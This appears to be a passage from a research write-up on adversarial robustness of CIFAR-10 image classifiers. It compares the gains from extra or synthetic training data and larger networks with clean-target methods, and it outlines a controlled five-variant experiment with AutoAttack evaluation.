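Extra training images have a much larger effect than most clean targets. AWP, the weight-perturbation method, gives a WideResNet-34-10 85.57% clean and 54.04% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra data, according to the comparison by Waseda and colleagues. RobustBench lists AWP with extra data at 88.25% and 60.04% on the slightly shallower WideResNet-28-10, which is 2.7 and 6.0 points higher. Robust self-training, in which a clean-trained network labels the extra images, reaches 89.69% and 59.53% on the same architecture.

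Synthetic images help small networks too. RobustBench lists a variant of ResNet-18 trained with 100 million of them at 87.35% clean and 58.50% AutoAttack accuracy. Lee and Chung's best ResNet-18 result from distillation, without synthetic images for the student, was 52.21%.

With abundant data, a larger model adds several more points. The method behind the 58.50% result reaches 66.1% with a WideResNet-70-16. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists it with two other models of that size, at 70.7% and 71.1%, so results can differ by five points even at the same nominal size. It presents these three as the leading models but omits the 75.28% model that Bunzel found at the top of RobustBench.

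Without extra data, network size matters less. Cui and colleagues doubled the width of the LBGAT network and gained 0.6 to 1.3 points of accuracy under AutoAttack and 0.5 to 2.1 points of clean accuracy across four settings. The AutoAttack gain is about as large as the gain from many clean targets.

Leaderboard models also differ in training length and other details, so these comparisons show the size of an effect but don't isolate its cause. The robust accuracy figures are upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them. In the documentation copied on Ecosyste.ms, RobustBench's maintainers invite anyone with a better attack than AutoAttack to submit it. Clean targets can be combined with extra data, but the experiments with small gains mostly used the original 50,000 images, so it is unclear how much of those gains would remain with millions more.

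### What a convincing test needs

A fair test would start from one training program and change only the extra target for the adversarial output. Five versions would separate the main explanations:

- no extra target;
- the output on another perturbed copy of the image;
- the clean output, with gradients flowing through it;
- the clean output with a stop-gradient;
- the clean output with a stop-gradient and the probabilities of the wrong classes shuffled.

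Replacing the clean input with a second perturbed copy tests whether any form of agreement between predictions would work as well as a clean target. Stopping the gradient through the clean prediction tests whether moving that prediction lowers clean accuracy, and this comparison should include separate normalisation layers. Shuffling the class probabilities in the clean target tests whether information about similar classes helps beyond the effect of having a soft target.

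Researchers need to train each version with several weights on the extra term. Otherwise, a method can appear more robust merely because its chosen weight gives up more clean accuracy. Plotting both accuracies for every weight shows which version is more robust at the same clean accuracy. Researchers also need to use the same training attack, weight averaging and amount of tuning for all versions, and should choose checkpoints using images outside the test set. Their rerun of any published baseline should first match the original result to within the variation between seeds.

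The main robust accuracy should be measured with AutoAttack, alongside PGD with many steps, several step sizes and many random starts. If Square Attack lowers accuracy more than PGD does, the researchers should suspect gradient masking before concluding that the method improves robustness. Publishing the result for every test image would let others make paired comparisons.

The training time is manageable for small networks. Waseda and colleagues needed about two hours on one A100 graphics processor to train AR-AT with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and about ten hours with the WideResNet. At the ResNet-18 speed, training five versions with four weights and eight seeds each would take 320 hours, or about two weeks on a single processor. Those runs would be enough to detect differences of about half a point.
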